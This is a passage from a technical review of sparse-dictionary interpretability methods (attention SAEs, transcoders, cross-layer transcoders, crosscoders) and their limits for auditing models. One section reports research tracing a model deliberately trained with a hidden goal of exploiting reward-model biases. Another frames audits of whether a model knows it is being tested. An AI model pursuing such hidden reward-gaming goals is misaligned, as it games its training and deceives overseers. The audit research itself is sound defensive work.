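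Searching for latents also revealed more than labelling whole heads would have. The researchers looked at the ten latents most associated with each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, and all ten were closely related in only 14 heads. One head in layer 10 both copies digits and completes web addresses. The researchers confirmed this head's two roles without the SAE, by removing each head's output in turn and measuring how much worse the model did at the two tasks.

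### What a repeated name has to do with "and"

The most convincing result concerns unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "When John and Mary arrived, John handed the keys to". GPT-2 Small tends to complete such sentences with the other name, "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already worked out most of the mechanism. Heads in layers 5 and 6 detect that "John" is repeated, and later heads use this to attend to "Mary" instead. The early heads also pass on some information about position, but Wang and colleagues could not determine what it was.

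Kissane and colleagues removed the layer 5 latents one at a time at the second "John" and measured how much the model's preference for "Mary" fell. Hundreds of latents fired there on at least one prompt, but only three had a sizeable average effect. All three fire on repeated words, two when the word first appeared just before "and" and one when it first appeared just after.

That suggested an experiment that needs no SAE. The researchers replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts. They measured the model's preference for the right name on a scale where 100% is the unaltered model and 0% is the model with those outputs set to zero:

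| Change to the prompt | Preference kept |
|---|---|
| New names and extra filler text, but the repeated name stays on the same side of "and" | 93% |
| Only "and" changes, to "alongside" | 43% |

Five other substitutes for "and" gave between 29% and 68%. The model therefore mostly tracks whether the repeated name came before or after "and", rather than its position in the sentence. To find this with a linear probe, a researcher would have had to think of the distinction before labelling any examples, which is a good reason to use a dictionary first.

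The same dictionaries were less reliable elsewhere in the network. When the researchers replaced the attention output with the SAE's reconstruction, the model still did this task normally for layers 1–6, but layer 0 and layers 7–11 had noticeable errors. They suspect that the late layers need a separate latent for each name, and that such latents would be rare and hard to learn. Failing to find a name's latent in layer 10 would therefore be weak evidence that the layer doesn't represent that name.

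### Would the residual stream have shown the same thing?

These results show that an SAE can find features in attention outputs, but not that an SAE on the residual stream would have missed them, because the attention block's output is added directly to the stream. Kissane and colleagues used a public residual-stream dictionary for part of their analysis, and at layer 9 it contained two latents that seem to fire on names following "and". Unlike the layer 5 latents, these don't depend on repetition, but they show that the dictionary had learned something closely related.

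To find out whether one dictionary has a latent that the other lacks, someone would have to score both on the same labelled words at the same layer. The researchers knew of no induction latents in earlier MLP dictionaries, so they suggest that these latents may be unique to attention. But the people who searched those earlier dictionaries were probably not looking for induction.

Reconstruction scores can't settle the matter either. A common score is the share of the model's performance that survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations:

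loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

The attention SAEs for GPT-2 Small scored between 76% and 99%, but these scores are hard to compare with those for other sites, because each is relative to how much the loss rises when that site's activations are set to zero. Suppose (with invented numbers) that zeroing one attention output raises the loss by 0.1 and zeroing the whole residual stream raises it by 8. An attention SAE that adds 0.02 to the loss would score 80%, while a residual-stream SAE that adds 0.4 would score 95% despite adding 20 times as much. Kissane and colleagues point out this problem and recommend also reporting the raw losses.

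### Words with two meanings

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) compared the three sites directly in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*. They tested whether SAE latents distinguish the meanings of a word such as "space", which can mean outer space or the gap between someone's teeth.

The test has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. For each sentence, the researchers recorded which latent was most active on the word. Ideally, this latent is the same for both sentences when the meaning is the same and different when the meaning differs. Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs with a matching latent, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs without one. The researchers also report F1, which combines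 recall with precision, the share of pairs with a matching latent that have the same meaning.

Minegishi and colleagues compared the sites only at the fourth layer of GPT-2 Small. The attention SAE had higher specificity but lower F1 than the residual-stream and MLP SAEs. They chart these scores without giving exact values, and describe the gap in specificity as marked. They conclude that attention helps the model tell meanings apart.

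That conclusion needs more than these two scores. By the researchers' own calculation, an SAE whose strongest latent was random would have almost perfect specificity, because two sentences would hardly ever share a latent. Its F1 would be close to zero. Higher specificity with lower F1 is therefore what we should expect from a dictionary that is simply less consistent. To see how this works, take the scores that Minegishi and colleagues report for a public GPT-2 Small dictionary and suppose that 40% of its matches break at random:

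| | Recall | Specificity | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public dictionary | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| The same, with 40% of matches broken | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Random latents | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Specificity rises from 0.38 to 0.63, but the dictionary gets worse at separating meanings. Accuracy shows this because the test has equal numbers of both kinds of pair. The researchers recommend accuracy or F1 if one must use a single score, and attention outputs had the lowest F1.

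The attention result also has a less discouraging explanation. The residual stream contains the word's own embedding, so its strongest latent may often be one for the word "space" in any sense. The attention output comes largely from the surrounding words, which differ between two sentences even when the meaning of "space" does not. Its strongest latent would then change more often in both kinds of pair, raising specificity and lowering recall. If this is right, the residual-stream SAE could still have a latent for each meaning, ranked second or third. The test would miss it because it checks only the strongest latent, just as a five-latent cutoff could have missed a London borough. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest latent may reflect something other than the word's meaning.

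The comparison used 24,576 latents and a sparsity penalty of λ = 0.05 at every site. The same penalty can produce different sparsity at different sites, because activation sizes can differ between sites and, as the invented example of a concept at two sites showed, whether a latent fires depends on how large the component is relative to λ. A fair comparison would adjust λ until each SAE had about the same number of active latents, or compare the sites over a range of λ values.

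These SAEs are also unusual in ways that could affect the results at all three sites. The standard version averaged 531 active latents, while the attention SAEs that Kissane and colleagues trained for GPT-2 Small had between 3 and 21. By default, the researchers also trained their SAEs on sentences from the word-meaning dataset instead of general text. These results may not carry over to the much sparser SAEs that most researchers use.

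The comparison of layers has a similar weakness. Specificity improved from about the sixth layer onwards, which the researchers take as a sign that the model works out meanings gradually. Accuracy did not clearly improve:

| Latents in the dictionary | Accuracy, layer 4 | Accuracy, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6,144 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 24,576 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 98,304 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

It is quite plausible that later layers separate meanings better, but a linear probe at each layer and site would be a much better test. The study gives no good reason to prefer one site when looking for a concept. It does suggest that results from one site may not hold at another, so searching only one site is risky.

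### Features spread over several heads

Several attention heads in a layer might each write part of a feature, so that no single head's output contains the whole feature. Researchers call this attention head superposition. It causes the same difficulty within a layer that cross-layer superposition causes between layers.

Kissane and colleagues found a possible example in their two-layer model, a latent that fires inside questions beginning with "Which" and raises the probability of a question mark. They used direct feature attribution and found that three heads each accounted for more than 10% of the variation in its activation. When the latent was strongly active, over 95% of the variation came from the word "Which", so the heads were copying information from the same word.

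Suppose three heads each contribute 0.4 to a latent that needs a total of 1 to fire. An SAE trained on all the heads together receives 1.2, so the latent fires. An SAE trained on one head receives only 0.4, which may be too weak or ambiguous for it to learn a latent. The spread alone does not prove superposition, because each head might carry the whole feature redundantly. To rule that out, one would have to check whether the feature can still be read from a single head.

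Reading all the heads in a layer together doesn't capture the full signal when it is spread across layers. If two of the three heads were in layer 4 and the third in layer 5, no attention dictionary would receive the full 1.2. The residual stream after layer 5 would, provided nothing had erased the earlier part, so in this case it would be the better place to search. The researchers' survey of all 144 heads also misses anything that depends on several heads working together, because it describes each head by the latents most associated with it.

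### Information that decides where a head looks

A head also uses information that never appears in its output. In the sentence about John and Mary, a head in layer 9 attends to "Mary" and copies the name into its output. It attends there because "John" is repeated and came before "and", but this information only affects the attention score. An SAE on that layer's attention output might have a latent for "Mary is next" and none for the repetition, even though the model used it.

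To find information of this kind, a researcher can break the score itself into latents. Suppose the activations at the position that is looking are a sum of decoder directions dᵢ with activation values aᵢ, and those at the position it looks at are a sum of directions eⱼ with values bⱼ. Leaving out normalisation, constants and reconstruction errors, the attention score is:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (W_Q dᵢ)·(W_K eⱼ) / √d_head

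The matrices W_Q and W_K produce the head's queries and keys, and d_head is the number of entries in each query or key vector. Each term corresponds to a pair of latents, one on the query side and one on the key side. A large positive term increases the head's attention to the key position, while a negative term shifts attention to other positions.

Kissane and colleagues did this for one route through the network, in which a head in layer 8 moves the layer 5 latents to the end of the sentence and a head in layer 9 uses them as part of its query. Eight pairs of latents explained 62% of the variance in the attention scores over 100 prompts. The pairs increased attention to the name after "and" when the repeated name had come before "and", and decreased it when the repeated name had come after. This is a single route in a single task, and the researchers list attention scores among the things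 their work leaves mostly unexplained. But it shows that dictionaries trained on vectors can help to explain attention scores, even though no dictionary takes the scores as input.

### Latents whose top tokens say little

The same idea works without running the model on any text, because a latent's decoder direction and the next layer's matrices are enough to calculate how the latent would act as a query or a key. Liu and Deng (2026) applied it in *Beyond Activation Patterns* to public residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

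Researchers often interpret a latent by its top tokens, the ones whose probability its decoder direction raises most. Liu and Deng found that only about a quarter of Gemma 2 latents had top tokens that formed a coherent group, such as variants of one word. They then calculated how each latent, acting as a query, would divide a head's attention among all the latents in the dictionary. They called a latent a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention went to ten latents. A key hub is a latent that receives an average of more than 25% of the attention from the ten queries that attend to it most.

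| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

These percentages depend heavily on the method. In real text, a head selects among positions that each have many active latents, while here it selects among individual latents, 16,384 for Gemma and 32,768 for Llama. The larger dictionary makes it harder for a few latents to dominate, and it may split one direction among several latents that each score lower. The gap between Gemma and Llama may therefore reflect differences between their dictionaries more than differences between the models.

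To check that the specialists matter in practice, Liu and Deng removed them while the model processed text. They compared the effect of removing each specialist with that of removing a non-specialist latent that fired at the same position and had a decoder direction of about the same length. In at least 93% of pairs at every layer tested, removing the query specialist changed the chosen head's attention more, typically by a factor of about 100.

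The factor of 100 probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers tested each specialist on the text that activates it most, where the other latent may have been barely active. Removing a latent subtracts its direction multiplied by its activation value, but they matched the two latents only on the length of the direction. They also measured the effect in the head where the specialist had scored highest. The result is good evidence that these latents affect attention, but not that they matter 100 times as much as equally active ones.

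In most layers of Gemma 2, latents without coherent top tokens tended to have higher attention scores than latents with them, although the two groups overlapped considerably. In the early layers of Llama, the pattern could reverse, and latents that recognise particular input words scored higher. Top tokens are therefore a poor basis for rejecting a latent. An auditor looking for a concept might dismiss a latent because its top tokens are meaningless, even though its main effect is to direct the next layer's attention. The text that activates the latent could still reveal the concept, and removing the latent would show whether attention changes.

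A latent that fails both of Liu and Deng's tests may still help to direct attention, because the tests measure effects only one layer ahead. The layer 5 latents in GPT-2 Small affect which positions a head in layer 9 attends to, and a calculation that stopped at layer 6 would have missed this effect.

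## Claude 3.5 Haiku: transcoders and the computation of MLP layers

Liu and Deng could calculate how a latent affects the next layer's attention scores because queries and keys are linear maps of the residual stream. An MLP block is harder to follow. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function, and a single SAE latent usually affects a great many neurons. A transcoder avoids this problem by learning a sparse substitute for the whole block. It reads the vector x that enters the MLP and predicts the vector m that the MLP writes:

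z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

m̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative entries to zero. Training minimises ‖m − m̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, which is the SAE loss with the MLP's output as the target instead of the SAE's own input. A transcoder therefore needs latents only for what affects the MLP's output, while an SAE on the residual stream needs latents for whatever the stream contains, including information the MLP doesn't use.

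### First results

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, carried out the first thorough tests of transcoders. They showed that one latent's direct effect on a latent in a later layer is a product of two numbers:

contribution = zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the earlier latent's activation value, dᵢ is its decoder direction, and eⱼ is the later latent's encoder direction. Only zᵢ depends on the text, so a researcher can calculate the dot product from the weights once for all inputs. The same calculation works with token embeddings. For one latent in GPT-2 Small's first MLP, the tokens with the largest effect were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the latent responds to Polish and similar surnames.

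The researchers also examined 50 random transcoder latents and 50 random SAE latents from layer 15 of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They could interpret similar numbers of each, 41 from the transcoder and 38 from the SAE. But 16 of the interpretable SAE latents seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the interpretable transcoder latents. The sample is small, but this difference is what one would expect if the SAE, which they had trained on the MLP's input, had to reconstruct each token's identity whether or not the MLP used it.

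Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) found a larger difference in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to guess which of 100 texts activated the latent, where half of them did. Guessing at random would score 50%. The researchers also measured how much the original model's loss rose when the dictionary's output replaced the MLP's. With 32 active latents, the results were:

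| Model | Guessing accuracy, SAE | Guessing accuracy, skip transcoder | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

A skip transcoder adds a term W_skip x to the prediction, which handles the linear part of the MLP's behaviour. An ordinary transcoder on Pythia-160M scored 78.7% for accuracy, but it increased loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the SAE did.

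These SAEs read the MLP output, so the comparison doesn't show that transcoders are better than SAEs on the residual stream. The skip term also creates a new way to miss a concept, because if the MLP's response to the concept is roughly linear, W_skip can reproduce that response without any latent.

### A dictionary that covers every MLP

A transcoder covers one layer. Training one per layer covers the whole model, but the same concept then appears many times. In an example from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". With one transcoder per layer, they found a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. Such chains arise partly because the residual stream's norm grows with depth, so a model has to keep amplifying information to stop it from being drowned out.

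A cross-layer transcoder lets one latent account for the whole chain. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If zₖ holds the activation values of the latents that read layer k, the prediction for the MLP in layer l is:

m̂ₗ = W₁→ₗ z₁ + W₂→ₗ z₂ + … + Wₗ→ₗ zₗ

Each W is a separate decoder matrix. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. For Copenhagen, the chain collapsed into latents at layer 1. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) similarly states that single-layer transcoders tend to learn a persisting feature again at each layer, while a cross-layer transcoder can let the earliest version account for the later outputs.

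Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries of this kind on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active latents per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error (share of the MLP outputs) | 11.5% | 21.7% |

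They then built a replacement model, which uses the dictionary's predictions in place of the real MLP outputs. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. This test was fairly hard because the researchers had picked prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Errors in early layers also carry over into later ones. The match may be worse for Haiku because its reconstruction error is almost twice as large.

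A dictionary of 30 million latents that has to cover a whole model will probably miss many rare concepts, even though a cross-layer latent can serve many layers. The largest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents for a single layer and still lacked latents for about 40% of London's boroughs.

Few models have a cross-layer transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million latents on Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip. Open tools such as *CLT-Forge* (2026) have made the work easier. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring dictionaries, several groups have reproduced many of the original findings on open models.

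### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the dictionary to trace how Haiku answers particular prompts, such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might have worked out that the state is Texas, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The researchers built an attribution graph for the prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents and the possible outputs, and its edges show how much each node directly contributes to later ones. They grouped latents with similar roles by hand. Dallas latents activated Texas latents, which combined with latents for capitals to activate latents that make the model output "Austin". The graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use the two-step route and a shortcut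 at the same time.

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the result on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents became less active, while the latents for saying a capital hardly changed. They then suppressed the Texas latents and switched on California latents, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that Haiku represents the state as an intermediate step. The method did not require choosing a layer in advance, unlike the search of Claude 3 Sonnet.

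Lindsey and colleagues also traced a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal: exploiting the known biases of reward models (the systems that score answers during training). One latent represented these biases. It fired on all 100 short prompts in chat format but on only one of them without that format, even though the dictionary's training data contained no chats. Suppressing this and related latents reduced the chance of one biased behaviour, adding an unrequested verse to a poem, from about 48% to 12%. So a dictionary can reveal a concept in conversations without having trained on any. But this dictionary's training data did include the invented documents that described the biases, and the researchers knew what they were looking for.

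### What the tracing leaves out

Tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Several of the reasons it fell short on the rest are directly relevant to claims that a model lacks a representation.

**Attention patterns.** Like direct feature attribution in GPT-2 Small, the method takes attention weights as given, so it can't explain why a head attended to a particular token. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph didn't usefully explain why Haiku chose 1945. Ameisen and colleagues later found three latents that fire on correct answers, and interventions showed that these were crucial. The dictionary already contained these latents, so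 a concept's absence from an explanation doesn't show that the dictionary lacks it.

The error term, m − m̂, is the part of an MLP's output that the dictionary fails to predict. The researchers add it back as an "error node" so that the replacement model's output exactly matches the original's on the prompt they are studying. Error nodes cannot be interpreted, and the graph does not show what produces them. When someone used scrambled text to ask Haiku for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful.

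This gap can be measured with the replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four ways of making a cross-layer transcoder sparse, and the best reached a score of 0.617. The other 38% or so of the influence came from error nodes, which could contain any concept.

The graph includes only latents that are active on the prompt, so it omits latents that matter because they are inactive. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" latents that are on by default and that latents for known entities switch off. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" latents are off, which is important to the answer but missing from the graph. The researchers found these latents by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

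The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them. They found none. Each latent covered only some of the contexts, and the latents in larger dictionaries were even narrower. Because the concept is split across latents, someone looking for a single latent would conclude that Haiku has no representation of being about to say "during".

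Rhyming poems show how hard it can be to interpret a failed search. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing them there changed the ending, but changing them at any other token had no effect. The researchers found latents for a planned word in only about half of the poems examined. They acknowledge that Haiku may not have planned a word in the other half, or that the dictionary may lack latents for those words. A linear probe at the line break might help decide between these explanations.

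The researchers also studied a prompt that requires the cosine of 23,423. Haiku gave an answer, but the graph contained no sign of a real calculation. The researchers say they can't rule out a computation that their method fails to detect.

### Two steps that look like one

A more fundamental objection is that a cross-layer transcoder may remove intermediate steps even when it predicts every MLP output perfectly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, demonstrates this with a tiny hand-built network. The inputs a, b, c and d are each +1 or −1, and the network computes whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

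e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If both pairs differ, one neuron in each pair outputs 1, and i = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Otherwise i = 0. The second layer doesn't take a, b, c or d as input, so the computation takes two steps.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer latents was ever active. First-layer latents detected the four input combinations for which the answer is yes and wrote the second layer's output directly. Anyone reading the dictionary would conclude that the network uses a lookup table, but separate transcoders for each layer recovered the true second step.

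The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. For each latent, it is:

λ tanh(c ‖w‖ z)

Here c is a constant and w is the latent's decoder vectors concatenated. If a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of 16 layers, ‖w‖ is √16 = 4. Sixteen separate latents that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have lengths that sum to 16. The tanh function flattens large values, which further reduces the single latent's penalty. Once an early latent is active, it can therefore write what later latents would otherwise write, with little added penalty.

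The evidence from real language models is less direct. In the LessWrong version of the work, the researchers report that their cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. They also studied how Gemma 2 2B reproduces the MIT software licence, which contains a list of verbs whose last item is "sell". Google's single-layer transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These latents fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them made the model output "selling" instead of "sell". The researchers found no counterpart to these latents in the circuits from a cross-layer transcoder.

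One commenter replied that one dictionary might simply have missed a latent. That is a reasonable objection, because different groups trained the two dictionaries, and differences in size or training could explain the result. Another commenter argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new kinds of input, which the study had not tested. The researchers answered that a cross-layer transcoder is meant to show how the model solved the task, and that two different methods can give the same answers on every input. But they accept that the licence example is not conclusive, because Gemma may use a lookup table, in which case the single-layer transcoders would be the misleading ones.

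Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged the general risk. In the Copenhagen example, the single-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph hides. They therefore test each explanation by intervening on the original model. On 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent. Predictions became much less reliable several layers after a change, but single-layer transcoders had broadly the same problem.

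Single-layer transcoders can also represent steps that the layer doesn't perform. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained one to imitate a layer that computes the absolute value of each element of its input separately. When one input vector made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a latent just for that vector, although the layer processes it like any other. An SAE can't be wrong in this way, because it describes only what a vector contains, not how the model produced it.

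The Texas example shows that cross-layer transcoders don't always remove intermediate steps. But their training encourages this, so the lack of an intermediate latent is poor evidence that a model skips a step. An auditor who wants to show that a model has memorised an answer should at least check single-layer transcoders too, and then test whether interrupting the suspected step changes the output.

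### Tracing attention

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) addressed the gap in attention. They split each attention score into contributions from pairs of latents, as Kissane and colleagues had done for one route in GPT-2 Small. They also recorded which heads carried each connection in the graph.

To do this, they replaced the transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. Two transcoder latents may be many layers apart, and the number of routes through attention heads between them grows exponentially with that distance. With an SAE at each layer, every connection spans only one layer. But the connections through MLPs are no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt it came from.

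With the new graphs, the researchers could explain both earlier failures. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copy "Sally" attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers prevented these heads from matching the aunt-and-uncle latents, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic aunt names. In the multiple-choice question, heads attended to the option where "correct answer" latents were active, and moving those latents to another option changed Haiku's answer.

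In a third example, Haiku answers "yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "no" when asked whether it is red. The researchers had expected the model to work out a banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear sign of this. Instead, one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they don't. Changing "yellow" latents to "red" ones in the input to these heads flipped the answer to "no".

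This is better evidence that a step is missing than a failed search alone, because the researchers also found and tested another way for the model to reach the answer. The model could still be using the step they expected as well, since models often use several routes at once.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) studied attention scores without first training a dictionary. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, they split the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts and found that attention scores are high when a query and a key align within one of them.

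### What a missing latent means

The loss functions show why a concept can be missing from a transcoder but not from an SAE. In the invented example of a concept in the residual stream, a latent with activation value z contributed (s − z)² + λz to the SAE's loss, where s was the size of the concept's component relative to the stream. For a transcoder, the relevant quantity is t, the size of what the MLP writes in response to the concept, relative to the MLP's whole output:

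(t − z)² + λz

If the MLP's output doesn't depend on the concept, t is zero and the best value of z is zero, however large s is. For example, one head could write a concept to the stream and a later head could use it, without the concept affecting any MLP's output. Even perfect transcoders for every MLP would then have no latent for the concept. The GPT-2 Small latents that record whether a repeated name came before "and" may be such a case.

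A transcoder latent can also fire when an SAE latent does not. In the invented example, the component was too small a part of the stream for an SAE latent to fire. If the MLP detects this component and writes a vector of norm 3 into an output of norm 10, t is 0.3. With the same λ of 0.1, the transcoder's latent fires at 0.25.

For a cross-layer transcoder, t is only what the latents from earlier layers leave unexplained. So a layer's MLP can play an important part in computing a concept even if the transcoder has no latent for that concept at that layer.

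| Situation | SAE on the residual stream | Single-layer transcoder | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stream carries the concept, but no MLP responds to it | Could have a latent | No reason to have one | No reason to have one |
| An MLP computes the concept from others | Could have one after that layer | Could have one at that layer | Could have one, but earlier latents may replace it |
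| Later MLPs amplify a concept from an earlier layer | Could have one at each layer | Could have one at each layer | Probably has one at the earliest layer only |

An auditor who wants to know whether a model has information about being tested should therefore start with probes and SAEs on the residual stream. Finding no transcoder latent for it adds little evidence that the information is absent, since it could be in the stream without any MLP responding to it. Transcoders are more useful for testing the narrower claim that the MLPs do not compute with the concept. That claim is still only as strong as the evidence that the concept is not in the error terms, in the skip connection, or split across several latents.

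## Crosscoders: one dictionary for many layers, and whether it finds cross-layer concepts

In the dictionaries discussed so far, including cross-layer transcoders, each latent reads only one layer, so it may receive only part of a feature split between two layers. A crosscoder latent reads several layers at once. Lindsey and colleagues proposed crosscoders in October 2024, in an Anthropic research update they described as preliminary.

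### The equations

Let xₗ be the activation vector at layer l for one token, and let L be the number of layers. The crosscoder adds up a contribution from every layer to get one list of activation values, then rebuilds each layer from that list:

z = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + E_L x_L + b)

x̂ₗ = Dₗ z + cₗ

Each layer has its own encoder matrix Eₗ, decoder matrix Dₗ and offset cₗ. Latent i therefore has a single activation value zᵢ for the token but a separate decoder direction dᵢₗ at each layer. Training minimises:

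Σₗ ‖xₗ − x̂ₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ (‖dᵢ₁‖ + ‖dᵢ₂‖ + … + ‖dᵢ_L‖)

The second term penalizes a latent for the length of its direction at every layer, called the decoder norm. A latent that doesn't help reconstruct a layer should end up with a norm near zero there, so researchers use the norms to judge which layers represent a concept.

Unlike the multi-layer SAE trained on Pythia, a crosscoder can track a concept whose direction changes between layers, as long as the concept is active on the same tokens.

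The invented example of cross-layer superposition shows what reading two layers can add. The stream's component along the direction d was u = p + q − r after layer 10 and v = 2p after layer 11, where p, q and r are each 1 if a property is present and 0 if not. A crosscoder that reads both can calculate:

p = v/2

q = ReLU(u − v/2)

r = ReLU(v/2 − u)

This is correct unless q and r are both present, in which case they cancel. The latent for q has decoder direction d at the first position and zero at the second.

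Reading more layers doesn't necessarily help find a concept whose component is too small to get a latent. In another invented example, a concept's component had a rescaled length of 0.03, and with λ = 0.1 a latent fired only above 0.05. The crosscoder's loss has the same trade-off at each layer separately, so a component of 0.03 gets no latent even if it is present at all 18 layers of a model.

Lindsey and colleagues also describe a version that replaces the sum of the norms with the square root of the sum of their squares. If a component has length s at each of n layers and the latent reconstructs it with length a, the loss is n(s − a)² + λ√n·a. The loss is smallest at a = s − λ/(2√n), so the threshold for getting a latent falls from 0.05 to 0.05/√n, and a component of length 0.03 gets one if it is present at three or more layers. This version should therefore be better at finding concepts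 that are faint but persist across layers. They used the sum of norms in all their experiments, which made the loss comparable with that of ordinary SAEs.

### Eighteen layers in one dictionary

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model. They compared it with 18 SAEs, one per layer, over a range of dictionary sizes and amounts of training.

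With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than the SAEs. One crosscoder latent can cover a feature that would otherwise need a latent in several SAEs, which leaves more latents for other features. The crosscoder also needed far fewer active latents to describe the whole model's activity with the same accuracy.

The comparison is less favourable to crosscoders when compute is held equal. Training a crosscoder with F latents takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs with F latents each. With large amounts of compute, the crosscoder needed about twice as much as the SAEs to reach the same loss. For an auditor who only wants to know whether any layer has a latent for some concept, separate SAEs are probably the better use of a fixed amount of compute. The crosscoder's advantage is giving the auditor one list of latents to check instead of 18 overlapping ones.

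The researchers tried to save compute by limiting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers. The loss changed steadily as they widened the window from one layer to all 18, and no width stood out as a good compromise. This result doesn't support a rule such as "search every five layers".

### Latents that fade from layer to layer

The researchers plotted the decoder norms of 50 random latents across the 18 layers. Most latents peaked at one layer. Some dropped off suddenly on either side, but many faded gradually and had a substantial norm at most or even all layers.

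Gradual changes like these could come from cross-layer superposition, with each layer adding part of the feature, or from one layer creating the whole feature and the next amplifying it. Suppose the component has length 1 after layer 5 and length 2 after layer 6. Layer 6 may have computed its half from the same inputs as layer 5, or it may have detected what layer 5 wrote and added more. The decoder norms are the same in both cases. A researcher could distinguish them by removing layer 5's contribution and checking whether layer 6 still writes its own. Lindsey and colleagues say more research is needed, ideally of this causal kind, and the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* interprets the result just as cautiously.

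Some of the fading may come from rescaling rather than from a change in the feature. The researchers rescaled each layer's activations separately before training, and the residual stream's norm usually grows with depth. If that norm doubles over six layers, a component that no block changes will be half as large after rescaling, and its decoder norm will fall by about half.

### Directions that drift

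In a random sample of 36 latents, most decoder directions also drifted substantially across layers, even where the norm stayed high, though they were much more stable than chance would predict. In one example, a latent persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly.

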